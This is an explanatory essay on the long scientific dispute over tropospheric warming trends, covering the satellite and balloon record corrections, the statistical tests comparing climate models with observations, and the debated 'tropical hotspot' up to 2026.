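The physicists David Douglass, of the University of Rochester, and Fred Singer, a long-standing sceptic, made this argument in 2004. Their paper with Pearson, *Altitude Dependence of Atmospheric Temperature Trends*, compared three climate models with observations, mostly from 1979 to 1996. The observations came from the UAH satellite record, a British balloon record and a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by feeding old observations into a weather model. In the models, warming increased with height and peaked at roughly 7 to 12 km, where it was up to twice the surface warming. The observations showed mostly cooling, which became stronger with height.

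Douglass and colleagues thought it improbable that three sources that agreed with one another were all wrong. They concluded that the models were more likely to be wrong, and that the surface record was also suspect because it agreed with the models.

This argument depends on the three sources being independent. The reanalysis used balloon readings and raw MSU data that its makers recalibrated against balloons every week, as Douglass and colleagues themselves noted, so an error in the balloon data would also affect the reanalysis. That left two sources, the balloons and the UAH record, and both turned out to have errors that made the tropics look too cool.

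A companion paper by Douglass, Pearson and colleagues, *Disparity of Tropospheric and Surface Temperature Trends*, traced the gap to the tropics. Between 35 and 60 degrees north, the surface had warmed by 0.22 °C per decade and the UAH lower troposphere by 0.24. In the tropics, the surface had warmed by 0.09 °C per decade while the lower troposphere had cooled by 0.06. Douglass and colleagues pointed out that city heat could hardly explain a gap that was missing from the most industrialized latitudes. They suggested instead that the temperature of tropical sea water was a poor guide to the temperature of the air just above it. But an error in the satellite or balloon data that was largest in the tropics would produce the same pattern.

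### New teams, same readings

In 2000 most of what scientists knew about the satellite trend depended on one team's processing. In *A Reanalysis of the MSU Channel 2 Tropospheric Temperature Record*, Mears, Schabel and Wentz (2003) reprocessed the raw counts from all nine MSU instruments to build a separate record at RSS. They began with the mid-tropospheric temperature, TMT, to avoid the extrapolation that makes TLT so sensitive to small errors. Their TMT warmed by 0.097 ± 0.020 °C per decade from 1979 to 2001. UAH's trend from the same instruments was close to zero, about 0.09 °C per decade lower.

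Mears and colleagues traced most of the difference to the correction for the temperature of the calibration plate. Both teams estimated this correction from overlapping satellites but got different values, which changed the offsets that joined one satellite's record to the next.

The daily temperature cycle was another source of error. A satellite passes over most places twice a day, about 12 hours apart. If temperature rose and fell in a simple wave, one reading would be as far above the daily average as the other was below it, and averaging the two would cancel the effect of the drifting orbit. The real cycle is lopsided, so averaging leaves a small error that depends on the cycle's exact shape. RSS took that shape from a climate model and checked it against the satellite data, where the modelled and measured differences between the two daily passes matched well.

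Competent teams made different but defensible choices with the same raw data, so their trends could differ without anyone making a mistake. The resulting spread is called structural uncertainty, and here it was more than four times the uncertainty that RSS had calculated for its own trend.

In 2003, Konstantin Vinnikov, of the University of Maryland, and Grody published a third analysis in *Science*, with a still higher trend. Iowa State University's *Satellite-derived Measurements Agree with Surface Temperature Trends* gives their result for 1978 to 2002 as 0.22 to 0.26 °C per decade, more than most estimates of the surface warming. Mears and Wentz, in *A New Lower Tropospheric Temperature Dataset Using Microwave Sounding Unit Measurements*, later put the range of results for this channel up to 2004 at 0.04 to 0.17 °C per decade. The highest estimate had fallen, but it was still about four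 times the lowest.

Tom Wigley, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, said in a statement carried by SpaceNews that the new RSS analysis undeniably agreed better with the climate models and the surface data. He was right, but better agreement alone is a weak reason to prefer the RSS analysis. If scientists chose the satellite record that best matched the models, they could no longer use it to test the models.

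Qiang Fu, of the University of Washington, and his colleagues worked on a different problem in *Nature* in 2004. They wanted to remove the stratosphere's influence from TMT without the extrapolation behind TLT, so they used the MSU's fourth channel, which measures the lower stratosphere (TLS). With balloon profiles as a guide, they looked for the combination of the two channels that best matched the air between about 1.5 and 9 km. For the global average they found:

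T_troposphere = 1.156 × TMT − 0.153 × TLS

As in the TLT formula, the two weights add up to almost exactly 1. But this combination increases random errors by only about 17 per cent, because √(1.156² + 0.153²) = 1.17, while TLT multiplies them by five. Version D of the UAH record, which ran to 1998, had TMT warming by 0.04 °C per decade and the stratosphere cooling by 0.49. With those trends the formula gives

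1.156 × 0.04 + 0.153 × 0.49 = 0.12 °C per decade

This is three times the TMT trend and twice UAH's own TLT trend, without any change to UAH's data.

Simon Tett and Peter Thorne, two British climate scientists, replied in the same journal that the formula infers the temperature of the troposphere statistically and does not measure it directly. Mears and Wentz repeated this objection. The formula depends partly on different levels of the stratosphere cooling together. The fourth channel is most sensitive to air above the part of the stratosphere that affects TMT, so the formula gives the lowest stratosphere a small positive weight and the air above it a negative one. The two cancel if both layers cool at similar rates. If the higher layer cooled much faster, the formula would show false warming in the troposphere.

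Fu and colleagues published a response, and the method came into routine use. In NOAA's *Upper Air Highlights* for 2010, correcting for the stratosphere raised the mid-tropospheric trend from 0.09 to 0.16 °C per decade in the RSS data and from 0.05 to 0.12 in the UAH data. Because the correction added 0.07 to both trends, the difference between the teams stayed at 0.04.

Douglass and colleagues dismissed the results of Fu and of Vinnikov and Grody, arguing that balloon data had independently confirmed only the UAH record. In August 2005 *Science* released three papers online on the same day, two of which undermined this argument. One found an error in the UAH record, and the other found one in the balloon data.

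### A correction with the wrong sign

UAH corrected for diurnal drift by comparing the two sides of the satellite's scan. When the satellite is heading north, local time is slightly later on the ground to its right than to its left. Dividing the temperature difference between the two sides by the time difference should therefore give the hourly rate of warming or cooling.

This can work for a single pair of views, but TLT combines several. For the left side alone, with T₁ as the view at the outer edge and T₄ as the one nearest the middle, the formula is

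TLT_left = 2(T₃ + T₄) − 1.5(T₁ + T₂)

The four views see places where the local time is about 35, 25, 17 and 11 minutes earlier than directly below the satellite. Mears and Wentz imagined a morning when the ground and all the air above it warm by 1 °C per hour. The left side is about 20 minutes behind on average, so its TLT should be about 0.33 °C lower than the value directly below the satellite. The four readings are low by 0.59, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.18 °C, but the formula subtracts the two that are furthest behind:

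2 × (−0.29 − 0.18) − 1.5 × (−0.59 − 0.42) ≈ +0.6 °C

The left side appears warmer than the middle, though it should appear cooler. Anyone using the UAH method would conclude that the air was cooling during the morning and give the drift correction the wrong sign.

Mears and Wentz also tried a case in which only the ground warms during the day. The method then gave the right sign but only about a third of the true effect. Most real places lie between these two cases, so the error was large nearly everywhere.

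Two features of UAH's corrections suggested an error. In the tropics, UAH had adjusted NOAA-11's TLT readings in the opposite direction from both teams' TMT adjustments. Much of the daily cycle comes from the ground, which affects TLT more than TMT, so the TLT correction should have had the same sign and been larger. UAH had also made a large correction to TMT over the far southern oceans, where the water temperature hardly changes between day and night. Mears and Wentz thought that a slight tilt of the satellite might explain this, because a tilt also makes the two sides of the scan differ. Fu and a colleague, Johanson, had already found that the records diverged at the NOAA-11 correction, but they couldn't say what was wrong with it.

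Christy and Spencer acknowledged the error and replaced version 5.1 of their record with version 5.2.

| Trend since 1979 (°C per decade) | Globe | Tropics |
|---|---|---|
| UAH TLT, version 5.1 | +0.087 | −0.015 |
| UAH TLT, version 5.2 | +0.125 | +0.051 |
| RSS TLT | +0.192 | +0.153 |
| Surface | about +0.16 | about +0.13 |

The new version closed a little over a third of the gap between UAH and RSS, both globally and in the tropics. In *Et Tu LT?*, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2005) attributed the rest to the way the two teams joined the satellites' records. Mears and Wentz gave the RSS trends an uncertainty of 0.09 °C per decade, a range that included the corrected UAH trend for the globe but not quite for the tropics.

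The two teams then argued in *Science* about how serious the error had been. Christy and Spencer pointed out that their new trend lay within the ±0.05 °C per decade margin they had given for the old one. RealClimate at first called this argument specious, saying the margin covered only the statistics of fitting a line, but accepted a reader's correction that it was meant to cover uncertainty in the construction of the record. So Christy and Spencer were right that their margin had covered the error of about 0.04. But RSS had used the same instruments and got a trend 0.10 above UAH's old one, which suggests that the margin was too narrow.

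### Sunlight on the balloon sensors

Even after the correction, the balloon records agreed better with UAH than with RSS. But sunlight heats the balloon sensors, and weather services corrected for this in some sensor designs but not others. If the uncorrected heating shrinks as sensors improve, daytime readings fall over the years even when the air has not cooled.

Analysts had already searched the balloon records for sudden jumps, but small changes spread over many stations are easy to miss. *Radiosonde Daytime Biases and Late-20th Century Warming* (2005), by Sherwood, John Lanzante and Cathryn Meyer, presented a way to measure the error without knowing when any station had changed its instruments. Many stations launch balloons at both midnight and noon Greenwich time, so the three scientists subtracted one reading from the other and followed the difference over the years.

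Away from the ground, the temperature of the troposphere varies by 1 °C or less between day and night. Known changes in the climate could have altered this difference by only 0.01 to 0.02 °C per decade. But in the tropics, at a height of about 9 km, daytime readings were nearly 0.5 °C higher than night readings around 1971, and most of that difference had disappeared by the late 1990s. If the sun had been heating the air that much less, the average temperature would have changed by 10 to 20 °C.

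The geographic pattern also suggested that sunlight on the sensors was the cause. If so, the midnight balloons should have cooled relative to the noon balloons over the central Pacific, where it is midday when it is midnight in Greenwich. Near the longitude of Greenwich, the noon balloons should have cooled relative to the midnight ones. The tropical stations showed this pattern most clearly in the stratosphere, where thin air carries heat away from a sensor poorly.

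Sherwood's team corrected each regional trend by adding the trend in the difference between day and night, multiplied by the share of the data that came from daytime balloons, which was 84 per cent in the tropics. The correction changed the tropical tropospheric trend for 1979 to 1997 from −0.02 to +0.14 °C per decade, with a sampling uncertainty of 0.04. In the northern middle and high latitudes, where stations were more stable, the trend rose only from 0.10 to 0.14.

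This calculation assumes that stations with only daytime launches had the same problem as stations with two launches a day. If so, the daytime-only stations should show more false cooling when compared with satellite readings at the same places. Sherwood's team predicted an extra cooling of 0.12 °C per decade in the tropics and found 0.13. The test used UAH data, but it needed only the differences between places, so the result didn't depend on which team had the right global trend. The samples were small, with 17 daytime-only stations and 8 others.

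The method detects only the solar error, and other errors could have the opposite effect. Christy and Spencer argued that some balloon data had spurious warming, and that the corrected trends for 1958 to 1997 were too large south of 30°N. Sherwood and Lanzante replied that this region included the far south, where stations are so sparse that the trends are erratic. But the paper had described the southern trends as unrealistically high. It concluded only that the uncertainty in the balloon trends was large enough to allow for the warming measured at the surface, and Sherwood did not claim that 0.14 °C per decade was the true value.

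Christy and Spencer also cited the agreement between their new record and US balloon stations. Sherwood and Lanzante answered that the old version had supposedly agreed with those stations too, so the corrected one ought to disagree. The most likely explanation is that the US stations could not detect the error. The error was largest in the tropics, and most of the balloon stations in UAH's comparisons were further north. An earlier UAH record had also matched the balloons even though it lacked the correction for orbital decay.

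### Amplification over months and decades

Santer, Wigley and colleagues (2005), in *Amplification of Surface Temperature Trends and Variability in the Tropical Atmosphere*, tested whether the rival records showed the amplification expected in the tropics. They used 49 runs of 19 climate models, two balloon records and the records from UAH and RSS, all for 1979 to 1999. For each they calculated two ratios:

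R_S = (size of monthly swings in the air) / (size of monthly swings at the surface)

R_β = (trend in the air) / (trend at the surface)

In the models and all the observations, month-to-month swings, mostly due to El Niño, were about 1.3 times as large in TLT as at the surface, as theory predicts. The size of the swings varied at least fivefold from model to model, but the ratio hardly changed. For trends, the models again gave a ratio of about 1.3, but among the observations only the RSS record came close. In the balloon records the ratio did not exceed 0.82 at any height. In the UAH record it was negative, because the surface had warmed while TLT had cooled.

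Either the atmosphere behaves differently over decades than over months, in a way that all the models miss, or the observed trends are wrong. Santer and colleagues thought errors in the data more plausible. A wrong offset between two satellites can change the trend greatly but barely affects the size of the monthly swings, so it would produce the kind of mismatch they found. The UAH record was also internally inconsistent, since its TLT cooled while Fu's combination of channels, calculated from UAH data, warmed.

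Santer and colleagues supported this conclusion with evidence other than temperature records. Satellites had measured an increase in water vapour over the tropical oceans, and the top of the troposphere had risen. Both fit a warming troposphere better than a cooling one. The water vapour is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of it lies close to the sea, where everyone agreed there was warming.

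The agreement among the 49 model runs is weaker evidence than 49 independent results would be, because the models all contain the same basic physics of condensation and could share a mistake about how it works over decades. Hurrell and Trenberth's 1997 argument had a similar weakness. But the condensation physics is simple and the monthly data had confirmed it, so anyone who expected a different result over decades needed to explain why.

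The comparison used UAH's version 5.1, which was already out of date when the paper appeared. The corrected version 5.2 didn't remove the problem. Dividing its tropical trend of 0.051 °C per decade by a surface trend of about 0.13 gives a ratio of 0.4, while dividing the RSS trend by the same surface trend gives about 1.2.

Schmidt, one of the paper's co-authors, wrote on the day of publication that the three papers had mostly resolved the discrepancy in favour of the models. That conclusion was reasonable for the globe, but in the tropics it depended on preferring RSS to UAH and on accepting that the balloons had missed much of the warming.

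### The 2006 assessment

The US Climate Change Science Program, which coordinated federal climate research, published *Temperature Trends in the Lower Atmosphere* in April 2006. Its organizers had assigned rivals to the same chapters. Christy led the chapter on instruments, and Santer led the one on models. Mears led the chapter on errors, with Spencer as a lead author and Christy as a contributor. Wentz and Vinnikov were both lead authors on the chapter about observed trends. Christy, Mears and Santer all co-wrote the summary.

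The summary stated that the global discrepancy "no longer exists", because scientists had found and corrected errors in the satellite and balloon data. From 1979 to 2004 the surface had warmed by about 0.16 °C per decade, and the five satellite and balloon records showed the troposphere warming by 0.10 to 0.20 °C per decade. Over the longer period from 1958, the balloon data showed the troposphere warming slightly faster than the surface, by 0.14 °C per decade compared with 0.12 °C. For the years since 1979, Wigley, Christy and colleagues could not say whether the surface or the troposphere had warmed more.

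This reversed two earlier conclusions. The 2000 panel had thought part of the gap was probably real. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had called it very likely that the surface had warmed significantly more than the troposphere. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) adopted the new position, reporting a surface trend of 0.16 to 0.18 °C per decade and satellite trends of 0.12 to 0.19 °C per decade.

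Newer simulations, as well as better data, contributed to the reversal. In the models the panel considered in 2000, the troposphere warmed at least as fast as the surface. In the newer simulations, the troposphere warmed faster in about half and the surface in the rest, so a small remaining gap would no longer have contradicted the models.

Christy had defended the original record for 15 years, so his name on the summary made its global conclusion hard to dismiss as the view of one side. But in the National Academies' *Major Review Comments* on an earlier draft, the reviewers wrote that the work had suffered because the authors were assessing their own research. They complained that the draft treated UAH and RSS as equally good without critically examining why they differed, and that it called Fu's method "controversial" with hardly any discussion. They asked the authors to resolve the difference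 between the two records or explain what analysis would resolve it.

The final version used Fu's method as one of its standard measures but did not choose between UAH and RSS. It named the way the satellite records were joined as a primary cause of the difference and said that corrections for drifting measurement times also mattered. The editors became more direct about the UAH error. The public draft, as RealClimate quoted it, referred to "a subtle problem" in one of the data sets, while the final preface said that a recent article had demonstrated an error in the original satellite record.

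In the tropics, the authors found what they called a potentially serious inconsistency. The surface had warmed by about 0.13 °C per decade since 1979, while estimates for the troposphere ranged from 0.02 to 0.19 °C. Almost all the model runs showed more warming in the troposphere than at the surface, but most of the observational records showed less. The modelled and observed ranges overlapped slightly, but only because a few model runs had unrealistically little warming.

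Wigley, Christy and colleagues favoured errors in the observations as the explanation, and thought the balloon data probably still contained a false cooling in the tropics. But they called the issue open, because the uncertainty in the observations made it difficult to tell whether the models also had significant errors.

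## 2007 to 2026: the remaining gap in the tropical troposphere

By 2006 Spencer and Christy agreed with their critics that the troposphere was warming. The two sides still disagreed about whether climate models overestimate the warming over the tropics, where the physics of moist air gives the clearest prediction. In models, the tropics warm fastest high in the troposphere, a pattern called the "tropical hotspot", but most observations showed a weaker one.

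Douglass, Pearson and Singer had argued in 2004 that the models were wrong. In 2007, with Christy as a co-author, they tested whether the models' average trend differed from the observed trend and concluded that it did. A 2008 reply by Santer and his colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, mainly because it added one term to the formula.

### The average model and the real climate

McIntyre and McKitrick (2009), in *An updated comparison of model ensemble and observed temperature trends*, set out both tests in the same notation. Stephen McIntyre runs the blog Climate Audit and Ross McKitrick is an economist at the University of Guelph in Canada. Both had already challenged the hockey stick reconstruction. The 2007 test was

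d = (b_M − b_O) / (s / √n)

Here b_M is the average trend of n models, b_O is the observed trend, and s is the standard deviation of the models' trends. Santer's group used 19 models, whose tropical TLT trends for 1979 to 1999 averaged 0.215 °C per decade with a standard deviation of 0.092. Dividing 0.092 by √19 gives the average an uncertainty of only 0.021. UAH's trend was 0.060, so d was about 7, and a value above 2 usually counts as statistically significant.

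Santer's group objected that the 2007 test treats the observed trend as exact. The Earth has only one history, and its particular sequence of El Niños pushes a 21-year trend up or down. If someone ran a perfect model 10,000 times from slightly different starting points, averaging the runs would remove almost all of this random variation. The observed trend would still contain it and so would differ from the average, which would lead the test to reject a perfect model.

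The reply therefore added the uncertainty of the observed trend, s_O:

d* = (b_M − b_O) / √(s²/n + s_O²)

One month's misfit in the UAH data had a correlation of 0.89 with the next, so 252 months counted as only 14.5 independent ones. Allowing for this raised the standard error of the trend from 0.031 to 0.138 °C per decade, which gives

(0.215 − 0.060) / √(0.021² + 0.138²) = 1.1

For RSS the result was only 0.4. Santer's group concluded that there was "no longer a serious discrepancy". But the uncertainty was so large that the test could hardly have detected one. McIntyre and McKitrick pointed out that the same method also found no significant difference between any of the satellite trends and zero.

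The reply stopped at 1999 because most of the model runs ended that year, although eight more years of observations were available. In a later version, *The Consistency of Modeled and Observed Temperature Trends in the Tropical Troposphere* (2009), McIntyre and McKitrick extended the observations to June 2009. They assumed that the model trends continued, as Santer's group had done in its supplement.

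| Tropical record | Model average (°C per decade) | Observed to June 2009 (°C per decade) | d* to 1999 | d* to June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAH TLT | 0.215 | 0.051 | 1.11 | 2.42 |
| RSS TLT | 0.215 | 0.140 | 0.37 | 1.08 |
| UAH TMT | 0.199 | 0.021 | 1.19 | 2.72 |
| RSS TMT | 0.199 | 0.104 | 0.44 | 1.41 |

The models now differed significantly from UAH but not from RSS. The observed trends had changed little, and the difference from UAH became significant mostly because there was nearly 50 per cent more data. McIntyre and McKitrick also ran a stricter test, subtracting each satellite record from a surface record to remove the El Niño noise they share. Both UAH and RSS then disagreed with the models when the surface record covered land and ocean, but only UAH did when it covered just the ocean.

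These results overturned the reply's claim about UAH. But they concerned only the average of the models, and the real climate could differ from that average while resembling some individual runs. McIntyre and McKitrick wanted to test this too, so they asked Santer for the monthly model series. Santer refused and directed them to the public archive, which held terabytes of raw output. They then filed freedom of information requests, and the journal told them its publisher had no policy requiring authors to share data.

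### Why the satellite records still differ

McIntyre and McKitrick concluded by calling for more work on the difference between UAH and RSS, because the assessment of the models depended on it. Three years later Stephen Po-Chedley, a graduate student working with Qiang Fu, traced part of that difference to NOAA-9, a satellite that contributed data for only about two years in the mid-1980s. UAH's correction for the temperature of the instrument was largest for this satellite, at nearly 0.1 °C per degree. In *Reconciling tropospheric temperature trends from the microwave sounding unit*, Po-Chedley (2012) compared the satellite's readings with five balloon data sets and found that this correction was too high by 0.051 ± 0.031. UAH had therefore removed too much warming from NOAA-9, and the error carried over to the later satellites. Correcting it would raise UAH's global TMT trend for 1979 to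 2009 from 0.038 to 0.080 °C per decade and eliminate the difference from RSS.

The UAH team criticized the finding and repeated the test with one make of US balloon. Po-Chedley answered that the signal becomes statistically significant only with about 35 stations or more. A sparse network can easily miss an error of this kind, and UAH's earlier balloon comparisons had the same weakness.

The other difficult join is between NOAA-14, the last satellite with the old instrument, and NOAA-15, the first with the Advanced MSU. While both were flying, NOAA-14's readings warmed relative to NOAA-15's, so at least one of the two was drifting. A team that relies on NOAA-14 gets a higher trend for the whole record.

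Christy's case against NOAA-14 appears in a university press release, *Weather satellite wanders through time, space, causing stray warming to contaminate data* (2018). The satellite should have crossed the equator at 1:30 a.m. and 1:30 p.m., but by 2005 it was crossing at about 8:00. Sunlight was also reaching parts of the instrument that had been in shade. Christy's team compared the satellite's data with US and Australian balloon records whose instruments had not changed, other balloon data sets and reanalyses. NOAA-14 showed more warming than any of the balloon data sets, and the team estimated that it had added about 0.05 °C per decade to the 39-year trend.

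This is fairly good evidence, because NOAA-14 drifted further than any other satellite in the record and the comparison used several sources. But it doesn't establish that NOAA-15 was stable. When the NOAA centre that makes the STAR record later recalibrated both satellites, it found false warming in NOAA-14 and false cooling in NOAA-15.

The teams also correct differently for the daily temperature cycle. STAR used the same model-based cycle as RSS but scaled it to reduce the differences between overlapping satellites, while UAH relied on satellite readings. A small difference in the estimated cycle matters when a satellite has drifted by six hours.

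UAH released version 6 of its record in 2015. It stopped using NOAA-14 after 2001 and changed its TLT formula to combine different channels instead of different viewing angles. The new formula no longer subtracts near-limb readings, but it measures a slightly higher layer, which lowers the trend by about 0.01 °C per decade compared with other records. RSS completed version 4 in 2017. RSS could not tell which satellite was at fault, so its standard version used both from mid-1998 to 2003, and two alternative versions each relied on one.

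Neither revision made the two teams' trends agree. In 2005, after UAH had corrected its sign error, their global TLT trends differed by 0.067 °C per decade. For 1979 to 2022, the difference was 0.08 °C per decade.

STAR's record made the largest single move. Until 2023 it had shown the most warming of the three. For version 5.0, Cheng-Zhi Zou's team took the newest instruments, on satellites that hold a stable orbit, as a reference and adjusted the older satellites to match them, working backwards in time. Po-Chedley, Christy and colleagues (2023), in *Tropospheric Temperature*, report that this cut the global trend for the whole troposphere from 0.23 to 0.14 °C per decade for 1979 to 2021. Zou and Mears were also co-authors of that report, so it gives the rival teams' shared account of where the records stood:

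| Trend, 1979–2022 (°C per decade) | Global lower troposphere | Tropical troposphere |
|---|---|---|
| UAH 6.0 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| RSS 4.0 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| STAR 5.0 | 0.13 (from 1981) | 0.10 |
| University of Washington | none | 0.16 |
| Three balloon records | 0.17 to 0.22 | 0.15 to 0.19 |
| Three reanalyses | 0.18 to 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.17 |

The tropical estimates now range from 0.10 to 0.19 °C per decade. In the 2006 assessment they ranged from 0.02 to 0.19, so the lowest estimates have risen, although the two ranges are not for exactly the same atmospheric layers.

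McKitrick welcomed the STAR revision in *The important climate study you didn’t hear about*, published by the Fraser Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank. He called the old STAR record "a lifeline" for people who thought the models were within the range of the data. The new record agrees closely with UAH, but partly by accident, as Gavin Schmidt (2023) showed in *A NOAA-STAR dataset is born* by dividing the TLT records into periods. Before 1995, STAR's trend was 0.16 °C per decade, more than twice UAH's 0.07. After 2001, it was 0.17, halfway between UAH's 0.14 and RSS's 0.20. STAR matches UAH over the full period only because it shows much less warming in the years between.

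The later years deserve more weight because STAR's reference satellites were flying then. For those years, STAR supports neither competing record over the other. Schmidt concluded that the satellite records, unlike the surface records, were not yet converging.

Researchers in 2026 were still using the same versions of RSS and STAR, along with a minor update of UAH. *Satellite Data Records as a Tool to Monitor Changes in Air Temperature* (2026) used these records and reported that the lower troposphere had warmed by up to 0.48 °C per decade since 2015, after adjustment for El Niño and aerosols. Both referees rejected the statistics, partly because the analysis did not appear to allow for correlation from one year to the next, the same oversight that had made the 2007 test too strict.

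### Water vapour as a check on the satellites

If the satellite teams cannot settle which record is right from their own data, water vapour might help. Warmer air holds more of it, and basic physics fixes the rate of increase as long as relative humidity stays about the same. *Using Climate Model Simulations to Constrain Observations* (Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues, 2021) examined this relationship in 289 runs from two generations of climate models. In the models, water vapour over the tropical oceans increased by about 8.6 per cent for each degree of warming at the tropical sea surface, 6.4 per cent for each degree in TLT and 5.4 per cent for each degree in TMT. The percentages fall with height because the upper air warms more than the sea surface, about 1.6 times as much for TMT.

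The models warm at very different rates, but these ratios hardly vary between them. That makes the ratios a useful test, because a run with few El Niños should give nearly the same ratio as one with many.

From 1988 to 2019, observed water vapour increased more than the satellite temperatures would imply. The mismatch appeared in every satellite temperature record but was largest in UAH, whose ratios of vapour to temperature were at least 10 standard deviations from the models' average. UAH's TMT also warmed too little compared with the sea surface, whichever of four sea temperature records Santer and colleagues used. The closest matches came from the two records with the most warming, STAR 4.1 and the version of RSS that relied on NOAA-14.

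So the satellites may have underestimated the warming, or the water vapour record may show too large an increase. Santer's group could not decide between the two because only RSS had produced a long enough vapour record. They noted that balloons and measurements of how GPS signals bend in the air had both shown more tropospheric warming than the microwave instruments between 2002 and 2018, which favoured a temperature error.

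Spencer (2021), in *Biased Media Reporting on the New Santer et al. Study*, replied that most water vapour lies in the lowest layer of air, so the total amount is a poor guide to temperatures several kilometres up. The vapour measurement also depends on an assumption about how moisture varies with height. If most of the added vapour stayed near the sea, where the air is warmer than the calculation assumes, the measured increase would be too large.

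These are reasonable objections to the vapour ratios, but they don't explain UAH's low ratio of air to sea temperature, which uses no vapour data. To explain that, Spencer has to argue that the models get the amplification wrong. The models reproduce amplification well from month to month, and Santer and colleagues thought it unlikely that an error would appear only over decades. Spencer's answer is that rain may remove moisture more efficiently as the climate warms, and that the models don't represent this process well.

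The test was also weakened two years later, when version 5.0 replaced STAR 4.1, one of the test's two best performers. Version 5.0 has the lowest tropical trend in the table above, so either it removes real warming or the ratios favoured the wrong record.

### The pattern in the Pacific

Another explanation is that the satellite trends are right and much of the gap comes from natural variability. A La Niña, the opposite of an El Niño, cools the central and eastern tropical Pacific and the air above the tropics. Since 1979 the eastern Pacific has warmed more slowly than the western Pacific, so the long-term pattern resembles a La Niña, which would slow the warming of the air.

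On average, climate models warm the tropical mid-troposphere about twice as fast as the satellites show. Models have their own El Niños and La Niñas, but not in the same years as the real ocean. In *Natural variability contributes to model–satellite differences in tropical tropospheric warming* (2021), Po-Chedley, Santer and colleagues used many runs of a single model, whose differences came only from chance. The trends for 1979 to 2018 varied widely, and some runs fell within the satellite range. In those runs the central and eastern Pacific had warmed relatively little, as in the real ocean. The researchers concluded that natural variability could explain the gap even over 40 years.

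In a second paper, *Internal variability and forcing influence model–satellite differences* (2022), Po-Chedley, Fasullo and colleagues also attributed part of the gap to an error in the models' inputs. In the latest generation of models, the figures for smoke from burning forests and other vegetation contained a discontinuity, which made at least one model warm too fast. They concluded that natural variability and such input errors largely explained the difference between the models and the satellites.

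This explanation works only if the Pacific pattern is natural. If greenhouse gases are producing it, nearly all the models are missing part of the climate's response to them. *A Land-Sea Contrast Pattern in Surface Temperature and Atmospheric Circulation Trends* (2026) argues along these lines that the land has helped to drive the pattern by warming faster than the ocean, and that this is a likely source of the models' error. The models predict a faint La Niña-like trend, much weaker than the one observed from 1979 to 2025.

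The climate model CM4X complicates that argument. *Remote Influences of Land Surface Temperature and their Implications* (2026) found that CM4X generally fails to reproduce the Pacific trend, with only a few of its 10 runs showing cooling in the southeast tropical Pacific. But land in the model warms slightly too fast, so too little land warming can't explain the failure. The land is also too cold on average, which may matter.

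The few runs that reproduce the pattern suggest it could be natural, but their rarity could also mean the model is wrong. More runs would give a better estimate of how rare the pattern is in models. They can't show whether the real pattern is natural, because there is only one real Pacific to observe. If the real pattern is natural, it should eventually reverse.

### Models run with the observed sea temperatures

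Researchers can remove the Pacific error from the comparison by giving the models the sea temperatures that ships, buoys and satellites measured. The models then simulate only the air and the land. If the wrong Pacific pattern caused the whole gap, the tropical troposphere in these simulations should warm at the observed rate.

Climate models still show the tropical troposphere warming faster than observations do. In *Discovering the causes for model-observation discrepancy in tropical tropospheric warming trends*, a South Korean and German team led by Seong-Joong Kim examined this gap for 1979 to 2014. The team found that the pattern of Pacific sea surface temperatures accounted for part of it. They attributed part of the rest to a break in the satellite data around 2000, when NOAA-14 and NOAA-15 overlapped.

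Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator, ACE2*, found the same excess when they compared such runs with ERA5, a European reanalysis, for 1981 to 2014. The observed tropical trend lay below the range spanned by 90 per cent of the runs at nearly every height. They also tested two models that use neural networks. ACE2 learns the behaviour of the atmosphere entirely from data, while NeuralGCM calculates the large-scale winds from physics and learns the rest. Both matched the observed warming in the upper troposphere.

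Conventional models cannot simulate individual thunderstorms, so they use simplified rules for how rising moist air carries heat. The neural networks learned their own rules by predicting weather six hours to a few days ahead. Rucker and colleagues suggest that this helped them represent rising moist air better, which would mean the conventional rules are at fault. This is some of the best evidence for an error in the models themselves. But both networks trained on ERA5, so they may have learned its errors too. Most of the years in the comparison were also training years, though the networks did about as well in the years kept out of training.

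The conventional models also warmed the air just above the sea too much, although their sea temperatures were fixed, so part of the excess may come from the sea temperature data. But *A potential explanation for the global increase in tropical cyclone rapid intensification* reports that Keil and colleagues found that, for a given warming of the lower troposphere, models on average warm the upper troposphere too much. This makes a fault in how the models treat the upper air harder to dismiss.

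Spencer, a co-author of the Department of Energy's disputed 2025 climate report, makes the broadest case against the models. *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025* (Spencer, 2026) compares 39 models with Christy's averages of three balloon records, three satellite records and two reanalyses. All 39 models warm the tropical troposphere faster than any of the three averages. McKitrick and Christy found in 2020 that 38 newer models all warmed the global troposphere too fast from 1979 to 2014. If the models' errors were random, some models should have warmed too slowly.

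Spencer attributes the excess to water vapour feedback. Water vapour is a greenhouse gas, so when warming adds vapour to the air, the vapour causes further warming. Models with the strongest hotspot also tend to have the strongest water vapour feedback, and Spencer thinks the feedback is too strong in all of them.

The result is strikingly uniform, but it is weaker evidence than 39 independent failures would be. Balloons, satellites and reanalyses all measured the same atmosphere above the Pacific, so a natural slowdown in warming there would lower all three averages and put nearly every model above them. Many of the models also share the same faulty input on burning vegetation. Neither point explains why models still warm too fast when they are run with the observed sea temperatures.

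The shared report by Po-Chedley, Christy and colleagues lists natural variability, faulty inputs, oversensitive models and satellite errors as possible contributors but doesn't quantify their effects. The experiments with fixed sea temperatures make it unlikely that natural variability is the whole explanation, and the satellite records differ too much for satellite errors to be ignored.

### Global warming and climate sensitivity

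Even if the models' hotspot is too strong, the troposphere is warming. *Tropospheric Warming Over The Past Two Decades* examined six satellite data sets up to 2016 and found that every 20-year TMT trend was positive. At the surface, even the coarse models of the 1970s and 1980s correctly predicted the rise in global average temperature, according to *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*.

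Amplification hardly depends on what causes the warming, so a weak hotspot wouldn't show that something other than greenhouse gases was responsible. Stratospheric cooling is better evidence of the cause.

The implications for climate sensitivity, the eventual surface warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, are less clear. McKitrick cites work by Christy and Richard McNider, who concluded that the climate can be only half as sensitive as the average model. Their estimate is valid only if the satellite trend reflects the full effect of greenhouse gases. If the Pacific has temporarily offset some of that effect, the estimate is too low.

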